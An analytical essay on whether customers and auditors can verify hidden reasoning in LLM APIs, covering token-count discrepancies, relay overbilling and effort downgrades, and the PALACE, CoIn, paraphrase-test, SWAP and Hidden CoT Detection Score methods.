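A customer can ask for reasoning to be switched off, but the request may not take effect. When Moon tried to disable thinking for Claude Fable 5, the API returned an error, so a customer would at least know that the setting had not worked. The API accepted the same request for Claude Sonnet 5, but that doesn't show that the model wrote no reasoning.

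Outdated settings can fail without warning. Potash found that Gemini 3 uses its default reasoning level if a request contains only the older "thinking budget" setting, and returns no error. Claude Opus 5 ignores token budgets. A researcher could therefore compare a "small" and a "large" budget and unknowingly run the same configuration twice.

A request for reasoning can also have no visible effect. In a small test for *CTE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to predict how software behaves, Kimi K2.5 returned no reasoning tokens even though the researchers had requested reasoning.

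A count of zero thinking tokens can have several causes. Moon got this result from a simple test request to Claude Sonnet 5, but couldn't tell whether thinking was off or available but unused. *AI4Fire* (2026), a benchmark of wildfire tasks, adds that a gateway between the customer and the model may drop or translate the settings, and warns that a zero doesn't establish that reasoning was disabled. A model may also reason in its ordinary reply, and those tokens are counted as visible output. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), subtitled "LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To", compares several ways of preventing this. The strongest begins the model's reply with "The answer is".

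Providers also count reasoning tokens differently. OpenAI includes them in the completion count, while xAI, the developer of Grok, lists them separately. Potash saw an xAI response with 3,853 reasoning tokens and a completion count of 308. Anyone who took 308 as the total, as OpenAI's definition would suggest, would have missed more than 90% of the output.

The reported token count sometimes doesn't match the reasoning text visible to customers. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that the reported count for Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1,687 thinking tokens, 4.7 times the estimated length of the thoughts returned. The paper suggests that the API may count internal steps that never become text. A simpler explanation is that Google returns a summary of the thoughts and bills for the full version, but customers can't check this.

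Relays add another source of error. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to 20 relays and to the official APIs. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official APIs did. At one relay where the researchers could check the account balance, the customer paid for the surplus. The study found this surplus in input tokens, but a relay also controls the reasoning token count it reports.

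The names of effort settings are a poor guide to how much a model reasons. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) gave five models the same moral dilemmas with a light reasoning setting, and the average ranged from 33 reasoning tokens per call for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5-397B. A model can also reason at length on low effort. In the relay study, Claude Fable 5.2 at low effort used 15,680 tokens to correctly add up the digits of a 3,840-digit number.

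### Checking the count from outside

PALACE, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, estimates the hidden token count from the question and the visible answer. They train a small language model on examples that include the full reasoning, so the true count is known. The model reads the question, the answer and their lengths, writes some reasoning of its own and predicts the count. If y is the true count and ŷ the prediction, training rewards the model with

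R = max(0, 1 − |ŷ − y| / y)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one that is off by 100% or more scores 0. A separate classifier first sorts each question by subject, so PALACE can use a version trained for that subject.

Wang and colleagues count a prediction as accurate if it is within 33% of the true token count. For a true count of 2,624, any prediction from about 1,760 to 3,490 is accurate. PALACE's best results were 64% accuracy on maths, 65% on coding, 60% on medical questions and 88% on general questions. The general questions were easier to predict because most took between 500 and 1,100 tokens. A much simpler predictor that used only the lengths of the question and answer reached 68% on them.

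The method relies on the provider to release genuine examples of its hidden reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested it on public reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the method's accuracy on a closed service is unknown.

PALACE is also better suited to checking a large bill than a single answer. On maths questions, the errors in its individual estimates partly cancelled when added together, and one version's predicted total was within about 7% of the true total. But each estimate reflects how much reasoning such a question usually needs. Two calls that return the same short answer to the same question would get nearly the same estimate, even if the model had reasoned at length in only one of them.

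*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that needs the provider's help with every audited response. The provider converts each hidden token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and combines it with an embedding of the surrounding block of text. It then calculates a hash of each result, a short code that changes if the data changes. It hashes these codes in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single code remains. The provider gives this code to a trusted auditor. The code commits the provider to the whole set of tokens without revealing them.

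To check a token, the auditor asks for its embeddings and the neighbouring codes on the path to the top. For 2,624 tokens, padded to 4,096, the auditor needs 12 codes. If the auditor's calculation produces the same final code, the token belongs to the original set. This prevents the provider from simply reporting a higher number, but the provider could still add meaningless text. Two small classifiers therefore check whether sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

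In tests, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated token counts, but it caught 40.1% when only 10% of the tokens were fake. It also relies on the provider to build the codes from text the model really generated. Wang and colleagues, who include several of CoIn's designers, later objected that such a check offers little assurance when the provider controls the whole process and can choose what to reveal.

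### Why a correct count is not enough

Even an accurate token count doesn't show that the tokens contributed to the answer. Sun and colleagues describe CoIn's relevance check as a way to ensure that hidden tokens contribute, but it measures only whether the tokens and the answer are related in meaning. DeepSeek-R1's long discussion of the term "New World Order" would probably pass this check, even though a probe could read the final answer before the discussion began.

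A model can also do about as well with far fewer tokens. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), researchers made a small reasoning model less likely to write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Its responses to competition maths problems became about 1,000 tokens shorter, with little change in accuracy. A 1,000-token difference between two responses may therefore reflect a writing habit rather than extra steps that the answer needed.

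A higher effort setting doesn't reliably make the added text more useful. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) classified the tokens that AI agents wasted at different effort settings. At higher settings, the agents generally took fewer detours but repeated more of what they had already written. The overall share of wasted tokens didn't consistently rise or fall with effort.

A low token count is just as hard to interpret, because a model such as GPT-6 Astra can do several steps of reasoning without writing them down.

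## Does a change of wording separate recall from computation?

Paraphrase sensitivity is how much a model's answer changes when someone rewords the question but keeps its meaning. API customers can measure it because they control nearly all of the prompt. A model that has memorised the answer to one particular wording may answer differently when the wording changes, while a model that works the answer out should get the same result.

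Changing a question's wording does not reliably separate recall from computation, because models can recall a familiar fact from many different wordings, and a new wording can cause errors in a real calculation. Testers learn more by changing a number or a fact so that the correct answer changes too.

### One question, three changes

Suppose a model has to answer this question with a single number: "A baker fills 5 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 36 rolls. How many are left?" The model could compute 5 × 12 − 36 = 24, or it could recall 24 because the problem was in its training data. It could also take a shortcut, treating "left" as a cue to subtract and using the two largest numbers, which works here because 36 − 12 is also 24.

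A paraphrase keeps the facts and the answer: "A baker has 5 trays of 12 rolls each and sells 36 rolls. How many remain?" An indirect reference describes a fact instead of stating it. For example, the baker might have as many trays as a pentagon has sides. The answer is still 24, but the model has to take an extra step to reach it. An edit changes the answer. If the baker sells 40 rolls instead of 36, 20 remain.

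| Version | Recall predicts | The shortcut predicts | Computation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | 24, if the question still looks familiar | 24, if "remain" triggers the same rule | 24 |
| Indirect reference | 24, if the question still looks familiar | 24, because the rule ignores the trays | 24, if the model knows that a pentagon has five sides |
| Edit (40 rolls sold) | 24 | 28 | 20 |

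The edited question separates recall from computation much better than the paraphrase does. Suppose a tester thinks the two are equally likely, and expects the model to answer 24 to the paraphrase 80% of the time if it recalls and 95% if it computes. An answer of 24 would then raise the probability of computation from 50% to only 54%. Suppose the tester also expects the model to answer 20 to the edited question 90% of the time if it computes and 2% of the time, by luck, if it recalls. An answer of 20 would raise the probability of computation from 50% to 98%.

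Testers have to choose the edit carefully. With 6 trays instead of 5, the correct answer would be 36, but recall and the shortcut would both still give 24.

The 98% also applies only to the edited question. A model may recall the answer to the original and compute only when it doesn't recognise the problem. Answering 24 to the edited question is fairly good evidence of recall, but answering 20 doesn't show how the model answered the original.

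### How much paraphrasing lowers accuracy

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried the first two changes on six models. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from six MMLU subjects and had GPT-4o write a paraphrase and an indirect version of each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect reference |
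|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| **Average** | **61.5** | **56.4** | **54.5** |

Accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 percentage points on the paraphrases and 7.0 on the indirect versions. Reddy M and Karmakar take this as a sign that the models rely on familiar wording. The drops of about 14 points for Llama and Qwen are unlikely to be due to chance, but with about 100 questions, a drop of five or six points in a single model could easily be noise.

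Two of the six models also had odd results. GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, scored nine points higher on them than on the originals, perhaps because it had used wording it handles well. DeepSeek-R1 scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. In another of the study's tests, the other five models correctly filled in a word missing from a question 50–62% of the time, but DeepSeek-R1 never did. A fault in collecting or scoring its answers seems more likely than the researchers' suggestion that it memorised the questions in a "distributed" form. Without DeepSeek-R1, the average drops are 6.9 and 7.7 points.

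The largest drops for indirect references were in law and ethics, at 19.8 points each, compared with 2.1 in history and 5.1 in mathematics. The researchers connect this to a web search in which they looked for copies of MMLU questions, but the match is loose. Science and technology subjects had the most copies online and the humanities, which include ethics, had the fewest. Law and ethics questions often turn on exact wording, so an indirect description may have changed the right answer or made it unclear. (The subject results also imply an average drop of 11.5 points, not 7.0, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

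Another reason an indirect reference is a poor test of recall is that a model may fail because it can't do the extra step. Many models can't do such steps on multi-hop questions without writing out their reasoning.

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tested two 7-billion-parameter models on ARC, a set of school science questions. The models answered without a chain of thought. Each answered questions that the other had paraphrased, with the answer options unchanged.

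| Model | Questions | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 300 easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 299 challenging | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 300 easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 299 challenging | 75% | 69% |

Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points in all four comparisons. Some answers also went from wrong to right, which losing a memorised answer can't explain. Navarro Carranza checked paraphrases by hand and found that some added or left out information, which automatic checks had missed. If 7% of the paraphrases had made the official answer wrong, that alone could have lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by about six points.

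A paraphrase can easily introduce this kind of fault. If it drops the word "each" from the baker question, the trays may hold only 12 rolls in total, and a model that reads carefully might respond that there aren't 36 to sell.

### What happens when a number changes

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined paraphrases with number edits. They gave school maths problems in 11 languages to three Qwen models (7, 14 and 32 billion weights) trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They left the reasoning section empty, so the models had to answer immediately. They kept only the problems that a model got right at least once in ten such attempts, because either recall or latent reasoning could explain those answers.

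They then paraphrased each problem, or added 1 or 2 to one of its whole numbers. These are the English results:

| Model | Paraphrase solved, no reasoning text | Paraphrase solved, with reasoning text | Old answer after the edit, no reasoning text | Old answer after the edit, with reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70% | 100% | 31% | 25% |
| 14B | 86% | 100% | 27% | 16% |
| 32B | 81% | 99% | 32% | 20% |

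When they wrote no reasoning, the models gave the old answer to roughly 30% of edited problems in most languages, with a range of 27% to 52%. When they wrote out their reasoning, the range was 12% to 32%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models memorised some answers but recomputed most, even when they wrote no reasoning.

Both halves of that conclusion are less certain than they appear. The 30% probably overstates recall, because a problem counts as a match if the old answer appears in any of ten samples. If all problems behaved alike and the samples were independent, a 3.5% chance per sample would produce a 30% match rate. About 10% of the edits also left the correct answer unchanged. Because each edit was small, a model could also reach the old answer by miscalculating.

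The case for recomputation is also incomplete, because the researchers checked whether the old answer appeared but not whether the new correct one did. The answers to the other 70% of problems could therefore include many wrong guesses.

The researchers would have had to rerun the original questions to know how much the paraphrase itself affected the scores. The models had solved every original problem at least once, but their scores on a rerun could still have been below 100%. A model that is right 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts, and it could easily fail on a second set of ten.

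Models seem to give the old answer rarely when they can write out their reasoning and each sample is counted separately. In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a bigger change to each problem by turning the old answer into a given and one of the old numbers into the unknown. The baker question would become how many trays the baker filled if 24 rolls were left. Across 20 open models and six problem sets, the models gave the old answer to between 0.2% and 2.9% of the reversed problems. The rate reached 5.7% in a cruder version, but that version often left the original question in the prompt, so some models may just have answered that question.

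In one response, a model calculated the correct answer but then gave what looks like a memorised one. It worked out that the answer to a reversed problem was −1, but rejected this because a number of feet can't be negative. Next, it wrote that 100 − |−1| is 20. The correct result is 99, but 20 was the answer to the original problem.

Failing a reversed problem is much weaker evidence of recall when the model doesn't give the old answer, because reversing a problem can make it harder or easier. For example, Gemma3-12B solved 14% of the 2025 AIME problems and 46% of the reversed versions. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence on memorisation suggestive because they couldn't check the models' training data.

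Even ordinary changes to the numbers in a problem can alter its difficulty. The GSM-Symbolic study made 50 variants of each of 100 school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. Models did worse on the variants, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-ran 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight.

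The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals. After Długosz and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. One of the eight, phi-2, no longer did worse on the variants when it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer. Apparently it could set up the new problems but got the arithmetic wrong. For two other models, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data.

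An edit can change something other than a number. In the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle about a game show, the contestant should switch doors. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a version in which the contestant should not switch. A model that answers "switch" to this version has probably matched it to the famous one. The paper also includes disguised versions of several classic puzzles with the same logic as the originals, and accuracy fell by more than 20% on average.

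### Why recall often survives a paraphrase

Memorisation tests based on rewording assume that recall is fragile. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) hypothesises that small random changes to a memorised text should make performance collapse, while performance on other text should decline gradually. In the paper's example, GPT-4o had to continue either a Shakespeare poem or a recent BBC article as the researchers corrupted more and more of the text. Its performance dropped sharply for the poem and gradually for the article.

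A poem is unusual because it nearly always appears in the same words. The training data gives the capital of France in countless different sentences, so a model can recall "Paris" from almost any wording of the question without computing anything. Rewording may therefore reveal recall of text that a model has learned word for word, but it doesn't reveal recall of well-known facts.

Shortcuts can still work after a change of wording destroys a sentence's meaning. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight language models on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, after removing all the nouns or shuffling the words. How much accuracy a model kept was unrelated to whether the test had probably been in its training data. The paper's strongest evidence comes from 368 new items that could not have been in any model's training data. Talman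 and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that accuracy on damaged sentences mostly reflects cues in the test itself, which let a model pick the right label without understanding the sentence.

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) compared models on seen and unseen sentences. Seven models had to decide what kind of causal claim, if any, a sentence from a medical abstract made. Half of the original sentences were in The Pile, a public collection of text on which six of the models had trained. The other half came from abstracts published after 2024. Including paraphrases, there were 18,366 sentences.

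The results showed no sign that familiar wording helped the models. For those trained on The Pile, accuracy differed by less than 1.5 percentage points between sentences they had seen and sentences they had not, and consistency across paraphrases was also similar. Both should have differed if familiar wording helped. When asked to choose between an original sentence and its paraphrases, these models picked the original 24.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

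There may have been no memorisation to detect, so this result doesn't show that paraphrasing fails to detect it. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues note that a model may need to see a text more than 100 times to memorise it reliably. The six models trained on The Pile also scored at or below the 25% expected from guessing on the main task, so they had little skill that familiarity with the text could improve.

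The study shows that consistent answers can be misleading. Depending on the model, 60–75% of questions got the same wrong answer for most of their paraphrases. The study attributes this to ambiguous sentences, but a model biased towards one category would produce the same result.

### Looking inside a model while the wording changes

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) examines how rewording affects a model's internal states. Asked to count the word "apple" in a list that repeats it ten times, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, 8 or 10 depending on how the instruction was worded. It gave the same answer every time for the same wording.

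Venkatesh used the logit lens to see which number the model favoured just before and just after a component in layer 26 of its 28 layers:

| Instruction | Before the component | After the component | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Count the number of times…" | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many times does the word…" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The list first, then the question | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Tally the occurrences…" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
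| A short command to count "apple" | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The same internal value led to different answers in the first two rows, and different internal values led to the same correct answer in the second and fourth. Someone who saw only the outputs could not have detected either.

Tokenisation can't explain the errors, since each of the ten words was one token. The model answered 10 when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words instead of spaces. When Venkatesh replaced the component's output with its average from lists of ten different words, the answer changed from 14 to 11, so the component contributed to the error but didn't account for all of it.

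Venkatesh concludes that the model has the correct count, and that a learned response to lists of repeated words overwrites it. A probe could read the list's length accurately at nearly every layer, which supports this. However, a longer list also makes a longer prompt, so the probe may have been detecting the position of the last token instead of a count. The logit lens also showed 10 before the component when the list had 11 or 12 words, so the 10 in the table may be closer to a rough estimate than a finished count.

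The wording seems to have determined whether the learned response took over, however we interpret the 10. This is the most important finding for a paraphrase test, because a tester who rewords a question may change the process they are trying to identify. The second answer would then reveal little about how the model produced the first.

It is unclear how often rewording a task changes the process a model uses to answer it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) traced the components responsible for a model's answers on 136 pairs of task variants. The components that explained one variant often did not explain another version of the same task. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tried lighter changes, such as turning a question about how grammatical a sentence is into an instruction to rate it. These changed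 the components about as much as using a different sample of sentences did. A light paraphrase may therefore leave the process mostly intact, while a new format may change it.

Small changes to spelling can also disrupt written reasoning. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o solved 42% of a sample of 100 school maths problems when it answered directly and 90% with a chain of thought, so working through the problems helped. After the researchers added typos, its accuracy with a chain of thought fell to 70%. A typo can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, and the model may misread the problem before it starts to calculate. A tester who took that drop as a sign of memorisation would probably be wrong about many of the answers.

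Paraphrase tests are also becoming less informative as models improve. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic and found that changes in format and wording largely didn't affect stronger models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that frontier models still lose accuracy on some altered olympiad problems. But if a model correctly answers nearly every paraphrase of an ordinary question, its success on any one of them doesn't show whether it recalled the answer or computed it.

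## Do controlled tests tell more than passive observation?

Changing a number in a question to see whether the answer changes is a small experiment. An auditor can run much more extensive experiments by choosing the questions, the settings and the order of the requests, while a passive observer can only study whatever answers arrive.

Suppose a company's staff use low reasoning effort for easy questions and high effort for hard ones. The logs might show that 90% of the low-effort answers were right and only 70% of the high-effort ones, even if higher effort would have helped on every question. An auditor can send each question at both settings, so difficulty can't explain any difference in accuracy. If the questions are new, memorised answers can't explain it either.

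Controlled tests are therefore much better than passive observation at showing how a service treats requests. It is harder to design a test that shows whether the model deliberated on a particular answer.

### How SWAP compares a service with itself

A customer who buys high reasoning effort through a relay can't see whether the relay passes that setting on. Wu and colleagues compared relays' answers with official ones for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and flagged nine of 20 relays for at least one model. When they retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag. Even a lasting difference doesn't reveal its cause, because a substitute model, changed settings, altered instructions or a stored reply could each produce it.

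SWAP, the test used in the November 2026 relay audits by Zhang and colleagues, compares a relay with itself. It uses only the quality of the answers, because a relay can fake reported token counts and response times.

For each model, the auditor picks a type of puzzle that the model usually solves at the paid effort but sometimes gets wrong at a lower one. One type comes from Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing any number of stones from a single heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. In one puzzle, the model has to name a winning first move for heaps of 8, 21, 33 and 61 stones. In binary, these numbers are 001000, 010101, 100001 and 111101. A winning move leaves an even number of 1s in every column. Only the last column has an odd number, so the model should take one stone from the heap of 21, 33 or 61. Only three of the 123 possible moves win, so a random guess would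 be right about 2% of the time.

The auditor then repeats these steps:

1. Generate a new puzzle of the same type and size, so that the relay can't have stored the answer.
2. Prepare two requests with this puzzle, one at the paid effort and one at a lower "control" effort (or with reasoning off). Each includes its own random identifier to prevent caching.
3. Toss a coin to decide which request to send first.
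4. Score both answers with a program. Record X = +1 if the paid answer is better, −1 if the control answer is better and 0 for a tie.

The auditor starts from the null hypothesis that the relay treats both requests alike. If it does, both answers come from the same process, so each is equally likely to be the better one, although many pairs may tie. If the paid answer keeps coming out better, the relay is probably treating the two requests differently.

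Sending both requests at about the same time also keeps changes in the official service from skewing the test. On four dates in October and November, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy at low effort ranged from 71% to 87% on the same type of puzzle. Someone who compared a relay's answers with official ones from another date could mistake such a change for cheating by the relay.

### Turning wins into evidence

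SWAP measures the evidence with an imaginary betting game. The auditor starts with one unit of money and, before each pair, bets a fraction f of the current total that the paid answer will be better. A win multiplies the total by 1 + f, a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, and a tie leaves it unchanged. After n pairs the auditor has

Wₙ = (1 + f X₁)(1 + f X₂) … (1 + f Xₙ) = ∏ (1 + f Xᵢ)

Under the null hypothesis, a win and a loss have the same probability, p. The expected multiplier for one pair is then

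p(1 + f) + p(1 − f) + (1 − 2p) = 1

The auditor therefore can't expect to make money if the relay treats both requests alike. As *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains, this holds no matter how the auditor bets, so a large gain is evidence that the relay treats the requests differently.

SWAP certifies the service as soon as the total reaches 20 times the starting money. This limits the risk of falsely certifying a relay that treats both requests alike to 5%, because under Ville's inequality the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 in fair bets is at most 1 in 20. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives a simpler case, where the chance of ever doubling the money is at most 50%.

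With f = 0.5, seven straight wins bring the total to 1.5⁷, or 17.1, and an eighth brings it to 25.6, past the threshold. Ville's inequality limits the chance that a cheating relay ever passes the threshold, so the auditor can check the total after every pair and stop at any point. An ordinary 5% significance test doesn't allow this, because an auditor who repeated it after every pair would eventually certify almost any cheating relay.

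The best value of f depends on how often the paid answer wins, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. SWAP therefore spreads the starting money evenly over all values of f from 0 to 1 and adds up the results. If the paid answer wins s of the d pairs that don't tie, the total is

Eₙ = ∫₀¹ (1 + f)ˢ (1 − f)ᵈ⁻ˢ df

| Results, not counting ties | Total with f = 0.5 | Total averaged over f |
|---|---|---|
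| 6 wins | 11.4 | 18.1 |
| 7 wins | 17.1 | 31.9 |
| 8 wins | 25.6 | 56.8 |
| 1 loss, then 9 wins | 19.2 | 18.5 |
| 1 loss, then 10 wins | 28.8 | 30.9 |

By this formula, SWAP needs at least seven wins. (Zhang and colleagues also list two certifications after six pairs, which doesn't fit, since six wins give only 18.1.)

Ties are the main reason that audits take longer. The number of pairs needed to certify an honest service is roughly

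N ≈ ln 20 / (ρ [θ ln 2θ + (1 − θ) ln 2(1 − θ)])

where ρ is the share of pairs that don't tie and θ is the paid answer's share of wins among them. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.99 at the paid effort and 0.76 at low effort on the honest service. If the two answers to a puzzle are independent, about three quarters of pairs tie, mostly because both answers are right, and the paid answer wins 97% of the rest. The formula then gives 22 pairs. Real audits of this model took between 23 and 104, depending partly on how well low effort happened to do that day.

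### What the audits found

Zhang and colleagues tried SWAP on 27 models from 11 providers and certified 20 of them. Certification cost from about a tenth of a cent for Tencent's Hy4 Flash to $3.70 for Claude Opus 5.5.

On the relay the researchers built, SWAP certified every honest service and 3.7% of the downgraded ones. It certified none of the downgraded services that also added a delay.

In audits of seven commercial relays, six failed at least one audit. The seventh passed for all 20 models. The results for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite show how the same model can fare differently on different relays:

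| Relay | Score at paid effort | Score at low effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.06 | Certified |
| B | 1.00 | 0.11 | Certified |
| C | 0.07 | 0.05 | Not certified, apparent downgrade |
| G | 1.00 | 0.93 | Not certified, apparent upgrade |

Relay G's high-effort answers were all correct, so a customer who saw only those would have had no reason to suspect it. Only its low-effort answers showed the problem, because they were far better than they should have been. Eleven of the 20 failed audits were apparent upgrades like this one. These upgrades can cost customers money, because relays that charge by the token earn more when a model reasons longer. At one such relay, a low-effort request cost about five times as much as at another relay that ran it normally.

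A failed audit is weaker evidence than a certification. SWAP stops after three times the number of pairs an honest service should need or 20 pairs, whichever is more, and an honest service could fail if the gap between the two efforts shrank that day. But no honest service failed in the controlled tests, and chance alone is unlikely to explain scores like those on relays C and G.

### Seven models that SWAP could not certify

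For six of the seven models, the two effort settings produced almost equally good answers. GPT-6 Astra at low effort solved the hardest version of every type of puzzle. On even harder problems about counting permutations, it was right two thirds of the time at both settings. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the answers from the two settings tied in 29 of 30 pairs. Easy puzzles don't distinguish the settings because both answers are right, and on very hard ones both are wrong or hit the output limit.

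The seventh, Claude Fable 5.2, differed between effort settings only on very long problems. In one, it had to count the arrangements of nine letters that satisfied more than ten conditions. It got this wrong at low effort after about 11,000 reasoning tokens and right at high effort after about 22,000. A pair of such requests costs about $1.30, so Zhang and colleagues estimated that a full audit would cost over $10 and ruled it out as too expensive for ordinary users.

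They argue that customers lose little from a downgrade when the two settings perform alike. That is reasonable for puzzles, but they acknowledge that higher effort may matter more in writing or analysis, which a program can't easily score. The test also stops working on some of the strongest models, because they perform alike on both settings. An equal score doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra answered by reflex, because it may have reasoned at length on the low setting or worked out the answer without writing out its reasoning.

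### Why a certificate does not show deliberation

Zhang and colleagues interpret a certification as proof that the relay used the paid effort, but the test doesn't establish that. A relay could lower a "max" request to "high" and its answers could still beat the low-effort control. It could also lower both requests, running the paid one at low effort and the control with no reasoning. In both cases the null hypothesis is false because the relay treats the requests differently, but the customer doesn't get what they paid for. Halving the paid answer's advantage roughly quadruples the number of pairs SWAP needs, so it would run out of pairs before certifying many such relays, but the 5% limit doesn't cover them.

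A relay could also detect the audit. Wu and colleagues assume that an operator may behave differently when it detects a test. A steady stream of Nim puzzles is easy to spot, so a relay could run them at full effort and downgrade everything else.

Even if a relay runs the model at the effort level the customer paid for, we still can't tell how the model reached any one answer. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.99 at the paid effort and 0.76 at low effort, so at least 23 of every 99 correct answers at the paid effort were to puzzles it would have missed at low effort. It might have answered the other 76 correctly at either level, and the scores don't show which answers belong to which group.

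The scores can sometimes support a stronger claim than the certificate. On the honest service, Hy4 solved every Nim puzzle with reasoning on and none with it off. The puzzles were new and hard to guess, so nearly all its correct answers must have depended on the reasoning text. This is good evidence of deliberation from outputs alone. But such evidence requires an honest service, a task the model can't do without reasoning text, and a known correct answer. It also applies only to the task tested, so it wouldn't show how Hy4 answered a customer's question about tax law.

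### The Hidden CoT Detection Score

Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, tried to test for reasoning more directly. They asked a model the same question in three ways: with a request for step-by-step reasoning, with a request for the answer only, and with a neutral prompt that didn't mention reasoning. They treat similar behavior under the neutral and step-by-step prompts as a possible sign of hidden reasoning.

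They take six measurements of each reply, put them on a common scale and calculate the distance D between replies. The Hidden CoT Detection Score (HCDS) is

HCDS = D(neutral, answer only) − D(neutral, step by step)

If the neutral reply is 3.0 units from the answer-only reply and 1.2 from the step-by-step one, the score is +1.8. A positive score means the neutral reply is closer to the step-by-step reply.

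An outsider can take only some of these measurements. The last two columns of the table show how much closer the neutral reply is to the step-by-step reply by each measurement alone, for two versions of Qwen3-4B on 50 school maths problems from GSM8K. "Thinking" is the version trained to write long reasoning, and "Instruct" is the ordinary one.

| Measurement | What it requires | Thinking | Instruct |
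|---|---|---|---|
| Time per output token | Outputs and a clock | −0.11 | +0.07 |
| Share of two paraphrases that get the same answer | Outputs | +0.67 | +0.87 |
| Accuracy lost after adding a sentence about a barking dog | Outputs and correct answers | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Average token entropy | Token probabilities | +1.05 | +0.70 |
| Trend in entropy over the reply | Token probabilities | +1.22 | +0.83 |
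| Accuracy lost after erasing the internal states of influential steps | Internal states | Too few cases | Too few cases |

Most of the result comes from entropy, which customers of many commercial services can no longer measure. Of the three measurements that need only outputs, only paraphrase consistency contributed substantially. It was crude, because the two paraphrases were identical for 69% of the questions in the whole study. HCDS also includes an internal measurement, but this added almost nothing. The researchers could calculate it for only about 40% of replies, and it was usually zero.

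The unadjusted score often couldn't distinguish reasoning from long replies. It was clearly positive in five of eight control tests that used single-step sums or simple facts, such as the number of US states. Singh and colleagues therefore removed the part of each measurement that they could predict from reply length. The control scores then fell to near zero, with one borderline exception, while the GSM8K scores stayed at +1.87 for Thinking and +1.41 for Instruct. They point out that the adjustment can also remove real signal, because reasoning may itself make a reply longer.

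A more basic problem is that the neutral replies probably contained visible working. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, Instruct's median neutral reply was 254 tokens, compared with 372 when it had to reason step by step and 6 when it had to give only the answer. If the model writes out its steps under the neutral prompt, its reply will resemble the step-by-step one, and a reader can see those steps without a score. Singh and colleagues accept that HCDS measures resemblance and doesn't prove hidden reasoning.

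The accuracy figures are also oddly low. Both models solved only 40% of the GSM8K problems with step-by-step reasoning, whereas Google's much older PaLM-540B solved 56.5%. Errors in extracting or scoring the answers may have affected some of the measurements.

### Why the Thinking result is hard to interpret

HCDS requires an answer-only reply for comparison, but the Thinking model kept reasoning when told not to. On 500 GSM8K problems, it averaged 575 tokens under that instruction, compared with 24 for Instruct. In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Singh and colleagues reported scores of only 0.33 to 0.60 for Thinking, which they took as a sign that the model reasons whatever the prompt. They described Instruct's scores of 1.79 to 2.38 as their cleanest result.

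For the full paper, the researchers made the Thinking model stop reasoning by starting its reply with a made-up thought that said it had finished thinking, followed by the marker that closes the reasoning section. They did this with the answer-only prompt and the neutral one. With this method, Thinking scored higher than Instruct, the reverse of the order in the abstract.

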